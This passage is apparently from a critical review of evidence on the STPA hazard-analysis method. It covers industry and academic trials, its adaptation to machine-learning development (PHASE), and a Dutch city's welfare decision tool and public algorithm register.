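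A long list inflates the second row of the table less easily, and there STPA's lead over failure mode analysis falls to seven percentage points. The classification of types came partly from Leveson's own catalogue of control flaws, which may favour her method. I would also put little weight on the significance tests, because there were only three lists per method.

The same row is relevant to a claim in the *STPA Primer*, a guide to the method, that the causes STPA identifies are a "superset" of those that other techniques identify. Kim's slides on applying STPA to subsea equipment give some support for this, reporting that Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree analysis, plus additional hazards. But the Stuttgart groups using STPA missed, on average, three in ten of the types of requirement that the three methods found in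 total. These groups were novices, and experts might have missed fewer, but an institution using STPA for the first time will also have novices.

### The missile defence assessment

In the early 2000s the US Missile Defense Agency was connecting radars, ships, command centres and interceptors into a single Ballistic Missile Defense System. Separate programmes had developed these parts, each with its own safety work, but connecting them created new risks. The agency therefore carried out an independent ("non-advocate") assessment of the risk that remained. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the assessors used an early form of STPA.

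The assessors filled in a worksheet for every command. They first asked whether the command could contribute to a hazard in any of the four ways. They then searched the requirements, designs and test records, and interviewed developers, to find out whether the real system allowed it. Separating the two questions made the work easier to divide and let the assessors drop some entries early.

Pereira and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional interceptor system. A "fire enable" command tells the launch station to accept orders for a live launch. If the command is missing, no missile can leave, which is a military problem but cannot cause an accidental launch, so the analyst drops it. But a wrong "fire enable" could lead to one. The computer sends the command when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track, meaning a target it is following. Operators can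 set tracks to become inactive after a period without radar contact, at the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception. If an operator switches off all three options, every old track stays active. Someone could then enter "weapons free" by mistake and enable a live launch when there is no target, even though every component is working as its designers intended.

The example illustrates the reasoning well, but it comes from an invented system. Pereira and colleagues do not report how many flaws the real assessment found, how many people did it or how long it took. They write that the assessment gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, and that the agency used the results to plan fixes.

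Kim cites the 2006 paper for a more dramatic version, in which two people found so many flaws in three months that the agency delayed deployment by six months to fix them. None of those numbers is in the paper. They may still be correct, since people close to the project could have passed them on, but they should not be quoted as the paper's published result.

The assessment was also less independent of the method than "non-advocate" might suggest. Pereira was the missile system's safety officer, and Lee ran the consultancy that employed Howard. Leveson dedicated her 2011 book to the engineers who taught her system safety, naming Lee in particular.

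### Google's trial and what followed

Google adopted STPA to prevent outages, data loss and breaches of privacy. Google engineer Tim Falzone and John Thomas of MIT reported on a first trial in 2021. Two engineers had worked on it part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes their conclusion that an analysis done at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

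If "part-time" meant half-time, that is about five months of one person's work, which is little effort to prevent four major incidents. But the estimate came from the people who had done the analysis, and it was about incidents that had already happened. Even if the analysis had found a defect, a busy team might not have fixed it in time.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) gives a much fuller example. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service may use, and a program lowers the limit for services that consistently use less. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new limit well below what the service needed. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone that a change was pending. The limit fell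 after the delay, and a significant outage followed.

In STPA terms, the system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the loss, which left plenty of time to correct it. Engineers had thought a lot about how the program should adjust limits but understood much less about where its information came from. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that, as they analyse more systems, they keep finding that the feedback path is often less well understood than the control path.

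They report "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts, which Google addressed with quick fixes and longer-term engineering. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, reports that using the method at the design stage saved months of rework in one case, and that it has prevented major incidents. Google has also published a CAST of an incident in which its maps showed the wrong names for cities. In the podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google engineers discuss adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software. By March 2026 Google staff were helping to teach the method at MIT, where *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) used software outages as the class exercise.

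Google does not appear to have published the most important comparison, between outage rates in systems it analysed with STPA and in similar systems it did not. It is unusually well placed to make this comparison, because a large software company has many systems, frequent smaller incidents and good records, whereas a space agency might wait decades for enough accidents to compare. Google could even choose at random which systems to analyse first.

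### What it costs, and who can do it

None of these tests found savings close to what Leveson has claimed. She has told systems engineers that her approach is "orders of magnitude less expensive" than the traditional ones, which would mean at least a hundred times cheaper. L3Harris found hazards six times faster with STPA, but the Stuttgart students took 23% longer with it than with failure mode analysis, and Roche's drug safety staff found it too laborious for routine use.

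Part of the disagreement is over which costs and savings to count. Mylius argues that a flaw costs far more to fix late in development than early, so a slower analysis can still save money. He adds that an organisation can start with the losses it fears most and reuse much of the control structure in later analyses. His reply is sensible, but he assumes that the analysis finds a flaw that would otherwise be found late. None of these comparisons measures both the savings and the staff time for the same project.

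Training is a large part of the cost of STPA, and Google has found it difficult. Holthaus recounts in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company started with a class of 40 in 2021. Software engineers found the usual examples, such as the Mars Polar Lander, interesting but could not see how they applied to their own work, so Google wrote new material based on its own systems. A three-day workshop then filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most of them never tried STPA on their own system afterwards. Google has since moved towards short tutorials and recorded lessons with homework.

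Holthaus found it hardest to teach how much detail to put in the control structure. A typical one at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, which represent software that may run to millions of lines. Two analysts are also likely to disagree on this choice. If one draws an inspectorate and its laboratory as a single box, no later step will reveal that the laboratory's results never reach the inspectors.

Critics have reason to worry that the results depend on who does the analysis. The Stuttgart experiment can't show how much they do, because no two groups used the same method on the same system. MIT's *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) links poor projects to untrained teams and to the lack of a plan for reviewing the work. It recommends two to five days of teaching, a facilitator for the first project and periodic reviews. The US Air Force reportedly did all this in one to two weeks before test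 flights of an aircraft flown by AI.

Better training would probably help, but that explanation can become too convenient if people credit the method for every good analysis and blame the team for every bad one. Researchers could test it by giving several trained teams the same system and measuring how far their findings overlap. Older methods have the same weakness. Pereira and colleagues point out that a fault tree's contents depend entirely on the engineer's experience and insight, whereas STPA at least gives the analyst a fixed set of questions and leaves a trail for reviewers.

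### Long lists without probabilities

Each power an agency holds can be unsafe in four ways, so an agency with 20 important powers has 80 combinations to consider. If each combination has three scenarios, the analyst has 240 findings, about as many as the 250 risks on NASA's list, and no probabilities for ranking them.

Mylius defends the absence of probabilities, arguing that numbers can mislead when an event has no precedent and there is little data, and that expert judgement may then be the best option available. I find this a convincing reason not to invent a probability, but it does not help an official decide which of 240 findings to act on.

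There are several ways to shorten the list. An analyst can pursue only the commands that could lead to one chosen loss, as Mylius suggests, or drop entries that prove harmless, as the missile assessors did. HAZCADS adds fault trees to help engineers work out consequences and set priorities. In a 2021 MIT thesis, Gregorian and Yoo proposed another approach and demonstrated it on a military-style problem, the design of a future rotary-wing aircraft. According to MIT's summary, they ranked STPA findings by how effective the available safeguards would be, instead of using the subjective estimate of likelihood found in an ordinary risk matrix. A possible drawback is that a very unlikely danger with no good safeguard could rank near the top.

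Ministries have fewer of these options. Engineers can often obtain a failure rate for a pump, but nobody has a rate for how often ministers ignore reports. An official could still rank findings by the severity of the loss, the number of safeguards that would have to fail and the difficulty of the remedy. MIT warns in its advice on quality control that "Long spreadsheets are not enough". Analysts should highlight the most relevant findings for the people who will decide. Choosing those findings takes judgement, even though the procedure before it is designed to make every step traceable, so the analyst should record why the other findings received lower priority.

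### Who ran the tests

Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, also co-wrote the blind HAZOP comparison, the nuclear regulator's study, the FAA evaluation and the report on Google's trial. This overlap is understandable, because the people who develop a method are often the only ones who can teach it, and a test with badly trained analysts would be worthless. But even when the teams are blinded, the developers may influence which system is tested, how skilled the STPA team is compared with the other team, and whether a disappointing result is published.

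Others have also compared STPA with other methods. EPRI's study came from the industry that would have to use the results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a case study by a team with no members from MIT, and the Finnish research centre VTT reviewed STPA alongside three traditional methods for nuclear control systems. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner worked in Stuttgart, although they later published a study of a BMW cruise control system with Thomas. The Stuttgart experiment and EPRI's study both favour STPA, but they found that it took longer and needed to be used alongside another method. I think this summarises the evidence more fairly than the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods find.

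### Using language models to do the work

STPA mostly takes people's time, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. Thomas's 2013 dissertation gave the method a formal mathematical structure so that software could help carry out the analysis and detect conflicts between requirements. Language models can start from ordinary prose, which makes them easier to apply to a policy or a draft law. Mylius argues that STPA suits language models because it breaks the analysis into small, recorded tasks that a person can check later. He also cites a 2025 study by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that using such models for safety arguments should be considered experimental until research shows it is valid.

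*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents one such tool and an unusual check on it. Its authors, who regard cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA, applied the method to the tool itself. The controllers in their map include the language model, the software that validates its output, a voting procedure, the gate that releases finished reports and the engineer on call. They identified several hazards that an analyst working by hand would not face:

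- The tool fails to log a call to the model, so nobody can reconstruct how it reached a finding.
- The instructions that govern the model change between one run and the next.
- Someone tampers with the description of the system to steer the analysis.
- The tool emails a report while validation errors remain unresolved.

Each hazard led to a constraint on the tool. This makes the analysis easier to audit, but it can still be poor. Showing that the tool finds the right hazards would require something like the process industry's blind test, using a system whose faults are on record but not disclosed to the model. The test would be hard to keep blind if the model's training data included reports of the accident.

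When STPA is applied to an institution, a language model can fill in 80 combinations in minutes and write several scenarios for each, which makes the problem of long lists worse. The slow part is learning how the institution really operates, which takes interviews like those in the FDA's laboratory study.

### From control systems to institutions

Evidence that STPA finds more hazards in a valve controller does not show that it would improve the design of a ministry. Engineers can list all of a controller's commands, but officials can invent new ones, telephone a colleague, stall or resign. Google's engineers could repair most of what they found, whereas an analyst who finds a gap in a statute has to persuade a legislature to fix it. In the blind HAZOP study, an incident had already shown which findings were right. When an institution fails, experts often still disagree about the cause years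 after the inquiry has reported.

Some of the evidence seems to transfer. Google's observation that designers neglect feedback agrees with what investigators found at Walkerton and in the veterans' hospitals, so feedback is probably a good place to look first in any organisation. The training difficulties should transfer too, and may be worse in a ministry, where few people have an engineering background and much of the information has to come from interviews.

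The closest thing to a direct test is a 2025 MIT thesis by Lauren Gutierrez, who adapted STPA for designing organisations and used it to evaluate options for a reorganisation in the US Department of Defense. MIT's summary calls this a demonstration and does not mention a second team reviewing the same options in the usual way.

Nobody appears to have run such a test, though it would not be especially expensive. Researchers could take the founding statutes, written twenty years ago, of a dozen agencies, including some that later failed badly and some that did well, and disguise the names. One team would analyse the statutes with STPA, and a second team of experienced lawyers and auditors would review them in its usual way. The researchers would then count how many of the later failures each team had predicted and how many of the failures it warned about never happened.

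## Adapting STPA to the development of machine-learning systems

The programs in Leveson's examples did what their designers had written. In machine learning, developers choose the data and a training procedure, and training produces the program, called a *model*. Nobody writes the model's rules, so an engineer cannot check them against a specification. Researchers who wanted to use STPA on such systems had to show that an analyst could draw a useful control structure even when one component is a model that its developers do not fully understand. They were also analysing institutions, because teams in a company decide which data to use, what to test and when to launch.

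### The argument for transfer

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book to AI in general. Dobbe argued that developers should look for hazards in the whole system around a model and keep auditing it after launch, and that designers, operators and the people affected need compatible ideas of how the system works. Dobbe proposed using STPA to include both the AI software and the organisation around it in the safety analysis.

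This argument by analogy is most convincing for lessons that don't depend on how the software works. For example, a hospital can misuse an accurate model just as it can misuse a reliable pump. The analogy doesn't show whether an analyst can describe a learned model well enough to complete an STPA, which is a practical question.

In 2026, researchers were still making the general case for studying whole systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes it using disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, argued after a STAMP workshop at MIT that "AI safety" wrongly treats the technology as the system when it is only a component (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). On this view, companies should build safe systems around AI instead of waiting for the AI itself to become safe. That is good advice if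 the rest of the system can keep the model in check, which is harder to assume when the AI acts strategically.

### What practitioners thought

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners who might have to use STPA. The interviews took place between June and August 2022. The practitioners came from six companies and all worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. Most interviews lasted an hour. The interviewer first asked about current practice, then spent about five minutes introducing STPA and another five introducing failure mode analysis, with ten minutes of discussion for each.

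The practitioners described the kind of institutional gaps that STPA is meant to find. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but where a review was optional, only some teams used it. Reviewers could find a problem without having the power to require a fix, and companies rewarded product teams for launching. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative. A researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which the second step of STPA requires.

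Participants liked starting from the people who might be harmed, and many thought the method would help them see a model in its surroundings. Their objections were more specific:

- A diagram of commands and feedback would misrepresent some social relationships.
- It was unclear where to draw the boundary around a language model or image generator that had many uses, or none yet.
- Their companies lacked the skills and incentives. One product manager thought they would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

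They also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it. Rismani and colleagues themselves objected that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society. An STPA of software that classifies people by gender might make the software slightly safer, but it would not address the objection to automating the task at all. For that, a company would need another procedure and someone with the authority to cancel the product.

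These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, most of whom worked at large multinational companies and lived in North America. They knew their employers far better than they knew STPA, so the interviews are better evidence about obstacles to adopting the method than about its merits. An earlier study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), was less hopeful. According to Rismani and colleagues, it concluded from interviews with eight people that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

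### Three systems and nine diagrams

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried the method on three systems that differed in model type and in how people used the model.

| System | Type of model | Parts analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, under development at a Dutch hospital | Linear regression, a simple statistical formula | Preparing the data; developing and testing the model; use by doctors |
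| Automatic insulin doses for people with diabetes, under development in Canada | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error | Designing the model; running it in an artificial pancreas; prescribing and monitoring the device |
| Pictures for film storyboards | Text-to-image generator | Preparing the data; combining the generator with content filters; use by a film-maker |

They drew nine control structures, one for each part, to cover development as well as operation. In the development diagrams, most of the controllers are teams, which act on datasets and models. In the operation diagrams, the controller may be software. In the artificial pancreas, for example, the learned model sets the size and timing of each dose, a pump delivers it, and a sensor reports the patient's glucose level. The patient has no direct way to correct the model or the pump.

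The control hierarchy can also depend on a rule outside the software. If the hospital lets doctors decide whether to use the sepsis warning, the doctor is above the software in the diagram and the warning is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to use it, the software is above the doctor and the warning is a control action. Managers could change this rule without changing the code, and a test of the model's accuracy would give the same result before and after.

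Many of the development hazards were defects in the data. In the sepsis project, the training data might include measurements that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness. It could then do well in testing but fail to give the early warnings it was built to provide.

The insulin system gives a good reason to analyse development separately. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions in the operation of the artificial pancreas, all involving faults such as a wrong dose or a bad sensor reading. None directly concerned a social or ethical risk. Yet doses were being personalised partly because clinical trials often exclude people from minorities and people with several illnesses. The risk that the new model would also work badly for these people appeared in the diagram of the model's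 design process, where a developer might train it in a simulation that leaves them out. An analyst who had mapped only the finished device could easily have missed this risk.

### What PHASE changes

The team turned its experience into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), for people with no training in system safety. It keeps the four steps of STPA and adds advice on handling three features of AI.

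The first is opacity. Developers choose a model's architecture and training data, but they do not directly control, and may not understand, what it learns. STPA limits hazards to things the designers can influence, so it is hard to draw a useful boundary around the model alone. In PHASE, analysts instead draw boundaries around activities that people do control, such as processing data, evaluating a model or using its output. A lack of understanding can itself be a hazard. In an example about COMPAS, a program that American judges have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, one hazard is that the developers do not know how the model makes its predictions.

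Developers may also be uncertain about what a model can do. Its behaviour may change when they retrain it, and a generative model may turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. In STPA terms, a new ability can be a new control action, which an analyst could not have listed in advance. Under PHASE, analysts should therefore describe the context of each unsafe control action carefully and update the analysis when the control structure changes, which they can do only if someone notices the change.

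For systems with complex outputs, such as image generators, the PHASE guideline widens the definition of a loss to include poor performance and social harms, such as lost privacy or unfair treatment, as well as injury and other traditional safety losses. Analysts can identify the social harms by consulting published lists, regulations and the people affected. PHASE recommends a final list of at most ten losses.

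These changes are mostly advice on how to fill in the existing steps. Rismani and colleagues concluded that the main concepts of STPA readily apply to AI with a few adaptations. *RL-STPA* (2026), a later adaptation for reinforcement learning, argues, however, that the steps fit engineered components well but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network used as a controller. The two positions are compatible if PHASE works well for analysing the teams around a model but less well for analysing what happens inside it.

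PHASE also loosens some of the handbook's rules. One of its hazards in the sepsis case is that the doctor diagnoses the illness too late. Under the handbook's definitions, that is closer to an unsafe control action than to a hazard. The hazard would be that a baby has sepsis and is not being treated. An analyst who names the doctor in the hazard has decided where the fault will be before looking at the nurses, the laboratory or the alarm.

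In the COMPAS example, the wider list of losses includes both the loss of justice and the loss of the developer's reputation. A company can sometimes protect its reputation by keeping quiet about a fault, so an analyst who lists both losses also has to say which takes priority.

### From a loss to an overloaded review team

The analysis of the image generator's training data shows how PHASE can trace a harm to an organisational cause. Two teams control this data. A responsible machine-learning team decides what belongs in the dataset, and a product team designs the filters that remove unwanted material.

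| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Loss | The generated images lack diversity |
| Hazard | The training dataset does not represent a diverse range of people and cultures |
| Control action | The responsible machine-learning team sets the requirements for filtering the data |
| Unsafe control action | It sets them too late |
| Loss scenario | The team has too many reviews at once, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters |

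An auditor who looked only at the dataset would find the imbalance and might recommend adding more pictures. That would fix that dataset, but the next product could have the same problem because the review team would still be overloaded.

Rismani and colleagues also found a missing feedback path. The responsible AI analyst sends requirements to the product managers, who pass them to the data scientists, but the analyst gets no feedback about the dataset the data scientists produce. The researchers suggest that the company may need a *data quality approval mechanism*. This could mean that someone outside the product team has to approve the dataset before training starts.

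Approval would be a new control action, so the analyst should check it in the same way. An overloaded team could approve datasets too late or without examining them properly, much as the overloaded safety authority in the NASA simulation issued too many waivers. The fix would also need enough reviewers and a rule that training cannot start until they have approved the data. Requiring approval would not address another of the study's scenarios, in which the product team explains the product's purpose only late in the process. The reviewers would then be checking the data against the wrong requirements.

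It is unclear how many companies have this gap. The analysts based the diagram on interviews with experts and the published description of one model's training data, not on a study of a particular platform, and they assumed how the two teams divide the work. The finding is plausible, but unlike the gaps in NASA's written plan, this one hasn't been shown to exist at a particular institution. Staff at a company could check for it by asking whether the person who sets the requirements ever sees the finished dataset.

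### What the study left untested

No product team is known to have used PHASE in its ordinary work. The lead author did most of the analysis, taking 10 to 12 hours for each of the three image-generator diagrams. That is little time compared with the engineer-weeks that Google reported, but it does not seem to include the eight interviews and the 15-participant workshop that supplied the information. Students on a graduate ethics course tried an early version of the guideline, which helped the researchers improve it. Rismani and colleagues do not report how many hazards the students found or missed.

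The evidence comparing STPA with other methods is limited. The team applied both STPA and failure mode analysis to image generators and concluded that STPA was more structured and took better account of how a company organises its work. It gave no figures to support this and ran no blind test like the one in the process industry. The team checked its findings against published research and with experts. These checks can show that a hazard is credible, but not how many hazards the team missed.

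The study also does not show that the findings changed anyone's decision. The insulin system was at the research stage, and the sepsis model was running in the background without doctors using it. This could have been a good time to influence their design, but there is no record that a developer changed a dataset or postponed a launch because of the analysis.

The claim about governance goes furthest beyond the evidence. Rismani and colleagues expect PHASE to help improve governance because STPA has done so in other fields, but none of their nine diagrams focuses on a governance mechanism. In those other fields, STPA has mostly found gaps, and that record does not support a stronger claim for PHASE.

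A later revision of the paper acknowledges how much the result depends on the analyst. Analysts can include social factors in a diagram or leave them out, so the revision suggests that several people analyse the same system and compare their lists. It also accepts that describing relationships as control and feedback misses much of how people make decisions together, which was one of the practitioners' objections in 2022.

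Mylius connects STPA more closely with the rules that leading AI companies already have. Some of these companies set *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which they promise extra safeguards. If a loss scenario is possible only once a model can do a certain task, the analysis can help the company decide where to put the threshold. Test results would update the process models of the people who decide whether to release the model. Mylius proposes these links but says they need further investigation, including whether the benefit to developers would justify the cost.

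### Learning from incidents

Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of advanced AI by a large international group of experts. Dobbe welcomes the report's mention of system safety but argues that the technical view of safety still dominates the discussion. By then, engineers had begun applying STPA to machine-learning systems. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (2023), Crombie and Byrne tried it on language-processing software at the Aerospace Corporation. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024), Schulker, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed it for products built on large language models.

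A later paper from the institute, *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), examined 100 events from the AI Incident Database in which an AI system had caused tangible harm or nearly done so. It described them all using seven losses and 14 hazards, none of which was specific to AI. The most common losses were injury or death and damage to property, followed by lost freedom and lost income or benefits.

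This suggests that an organisation could take much of the first step of STPA from a standard list. But Rismani and colleagues found that losses depended heavily on the setting. The findings differ partly because the teams counted different things. Walsh and Schulker left out events without tangible harm, so their sample would not have included a loss such as reduced creativity, which is in the film-maker's case. Their list also cannot include a loss that has not yet happened.

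They then used CAST to examine a model that selected patients for an extra-care programme with few places. The model automatically enrolled patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Its developers had trained it to predict insurance costs as a substitute for medical need. Some groups receive less care than they need, so their costs are low for how ill they are. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that other patients who needed the extra care were not getting it.

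A retrospective study had already found the disparity, so the CAST is useful mainly for explaining why people inside the health system had not. The administrators who approved the model, the doctors who used it and the engineers who trained it all lacked feedback on how well it was choosing patients. Walsh and Schulker recommended publishing anonymised results so that all of them could see trends for different groups. They also warned against assuming that a doctor in the loop would solve the problem, because doctors might trust the score too much or share its bias.

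### A test with an opponent

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a more demanding test by the institute, in which one team defended an imaginary group of surveillance drones and another attacked it. A single person supervised the drones with the help of AI. The defenders used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA that covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents, to anticipate threats and choose protections. The attackers used a modified version of STPA-Sec and had incomplete knowledge of the system.

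Both teams identified the same four losses, but the defenders overlooked one hazard, that a drone might become uncontrollable. The attackers proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Three succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. These counts do not show how many of the successful attacks were also unexpected.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but the defenders in their exercise anticipated slightly fewer than half of them. Completing every step of the method therefore does not guarantee a complete list. The exercise also relied partly on judgement, since the outcome of at least one attack would have needed practical testing. There was no second group of defenders using an ordinary security method, so nobody can say whether failing to anticipate 11 attacks is a good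 or bad result.

Even so, the design addresses a weakness in the PHASE study, where nobody was assigned to find what the analysts had missed. An AI company could test its own governance in a similar way. One team would use STPA to find weaknesses in the release process, and another, without seeing that analysis, would look for ways an unsafe model could still be released. In an April webcast, the Software Engineering Institute (2026) was still introducing organisations to the basic method.

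## A Dutch city's welfare decision tool and its public algorithm register

STPA teams usually consult the people who design, manage or operate a system. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) also consulted people who challenge such systems on the public's behalf. The researchers examined how much an outsider could learn about one welfare tool and the institution around it from a Dutch city's *algorithm register*, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. They then used STPA to work out what could go wrong.

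### The register and the tool

The Dutch government launched a national algorithm register in 2022. By September 2025 it listed 1,000 algorithms, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Its stated aims include increasing trust in government and helping society check what the government does. Some cities also keep their own registers.

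Interest in such openness grew after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the scandal in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*. The tax administration kept a list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and its risk models flagged any signal about them for a caseworker to check. Until 2019 it also used data from the list to train the models, so past suspicion led to more suspicion. Another mark in the files meant only that someone should look at the case again, but debt collectors misread it as proof of fraud and refused people a personal payment plan.

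The newer study did not start from an accident, so hindsight is less of a problem.

The city in that study is anonymous. Its register lists 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones, each labelled high or low risk. One of the high-risk algorithms, Avola, advises caseworkers on whether people qualify for welfare benefits, but the caseworkers make the decision. An outside company, Bizzomate, built Avola. It is a *business rule engine*, a program that applies written rules to the facts of a case, and it does not learn from data. Its designers turned welfare law into rules, and legal experts validated them.

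The register entry lists the data Avola uses and the legal articles it applies. It also describes the caseworker's role and how to complain or request documents, and records that the city has carried out two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights.

### Who drew the map

Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, three of them on algorithm governance and one as the "product owner" who manages Avola. Two came from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city. The city council appoints the ombudsman, and the city has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. The other two worked for civil society organisations, one for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and one for the Open State Foundation. No caseworkers, benefit applicants or Bizzomate developers took part.

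The researchers first interviewed the city's staff, read internal documents and drew a preliminary map. They introduced the four outsiders to the register in a separate workshop. Two three-hour mapping workshops followed, one for city staff and one for the outsiders. Participants saw a 20-minute example of STPA and received a large printed copy of the map and a worksheet with 11 questions, such as what was missing from the map and where they would place themselves on it. They worked alone for 40 minutes, then compared notes and kept adding to the map.

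Two city employees and the four outsiders attended these workshops, which produced six annotated maps. De Troya and colleagues merged the maps into a single control structure.

Each group added what it knew from its own work. City staff added the aldermen, the politicians who had commissioned Avola and use risk assessment results to approve or reject such systems. The civil society staff added other places to complain, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the impact assessments and whether those assessments still applied to the version of Avola now in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly youth support organisations and counsellors who could help an applicant.

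The researchers did the rest of the STPA themselves, so the outsiders influenced the map but did not choose the losses. The published extract lists three: a citizen is denied benefits, the system's performance deteriorates, and a citizen cannot contest a decision. An ombudsman might also have listed going months without income while a complaint is pending.

### Four ways the safeguards could fail

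The register presents the caseworker's final say as a safeguard. In the first loss scenario, a check against government records fails because the data are out of date, which one of the ombudsman's staff raised as a possibility. Avola then wrongly advises against benefits. The caseworker assumes that a program that simply applies the law must be right, follows the advice, and denies benefits to an eligible person.

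The missing feedback is a warning that the facts behind the advice may be wrong. The caseworker may also have a reason not to look for errors. A civil society participant pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and they may have to justify departing from Avola's advice to quality assurance staff. If these staff review only disagreements, agreeing is easier. Avola's advice should therefore show how old the records are, and quality assurance staff should also review a sample of cases in which the caseworker agreed with the advice.

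A refused applicant can complain to the city. In the second scenario, the complaint goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible, who may have made the decision. Even if the caseworker corrects the mistake, the people who maintain Avola may never hear of it. The city sends incident reports to Bizzomate, but the outsiders could not tell whether these describe citizens' cases or are just technical logs. A wrong rule could therefore cause the same error many times while staff settle each complaint separately.

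In this loop, the product owner and Bizzomate need feedback from complaints. The city could make one official responsible for grouping complaints and corrected decisions by the rule involved, and for requesting a change when a pattern appears. The researchers inferred from documents and interviews that this feedback is missing. They did not examine the complaints themselves, so someone at the city may already provide it informally.

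In the third scenario, the complaint fails and the citizen goes to the ombudsman, who wants to know how Avola's designers turned the law into rules. The city can hand over its fundamental rights assessment, which mentions "legal tests" before deployment but does not describe them. The ombudsman therefore cannot judge from it whether the tests covered the citizen's situation.

The ombudsman lacks a record of the test cases and their results. More legal power would not solve this, because the city already has to cooperate with the ombudsman. The city should keep the record with the assessment and update it whenever a rule changes. If only Bizzomate has the record, the city's contract should require the company to hand it over.

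In the last scenario, which involves public and legal pressure, a civil society organisation wants to take the city or the developer to court and needs evidence. The register entry has little more than the word "yes" next to each impact assessment. The organisation can request the assessments under the freedom of information law, but the fundamental rights assessment contains no figures on Avola's errors.

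Publishing the assessments, with their dates, authors and the software version they cover, would save outsiders a formal request. But it would not give them the missing figures, because someone inside the city or the company first has to count the errors.

De Troya and colleagues use some of STPA's terms more loosely than the handbook does. They list "opaque decision logic" and a lack of sufficient information as system hazards. Under the handbook's definitions these are causes, and the hazard would be a state such as an eligible person having no benefits. If missing information is the hazard, more information is bound to be part of the remedy. They also list the ombudsman being "unable to respond" to a complaint as an unsafe control action, although this is an outcome and not a command. The scenarios are still plausible, but the study was about transparency from the start, and this shaped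 what they counted as a danger.

### An assessment without an error rate

The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence in it that Avola had violated anyone's rights. However, according to the assessment, nobody tracked error metrics. When asked which metrics the city used, its staff had answered that errors do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", which the city could not know without counting them.

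In one interview question, De Troya and colleagues quote the assessment as stating that there were no "proper tools provided for evaluation, auditing, and assurance of the algorithm", and ask why the city deployed Avola anyway. They do not report the answer. They suggest that staff lacked the time or expertise to complete the assessment properly, but allow that Bizzomate may have tested Avola thoroughly without the results being recorded in the assessment.

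This may be the study's most important finding about governance, because the aldermen rely on such assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. If the assessment includes no error rate, they must judge Avola without one. Yet none of the four scenarios covers the aldermen's approval, which is the most powerful control action the participants added to the map. An analyst could have asked what would lead an alderman to approve an unsafe tool, and whether anyone could later withdraw the approval.

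The city could make a rough measurement without much difficulty. A rule engine gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, so the city could run old cases with known correct outcomes through it. The city could also count how often caseworkers overrule Avola and how often complaints succeed, although both counts would miss people who accepted a wrong refusal.

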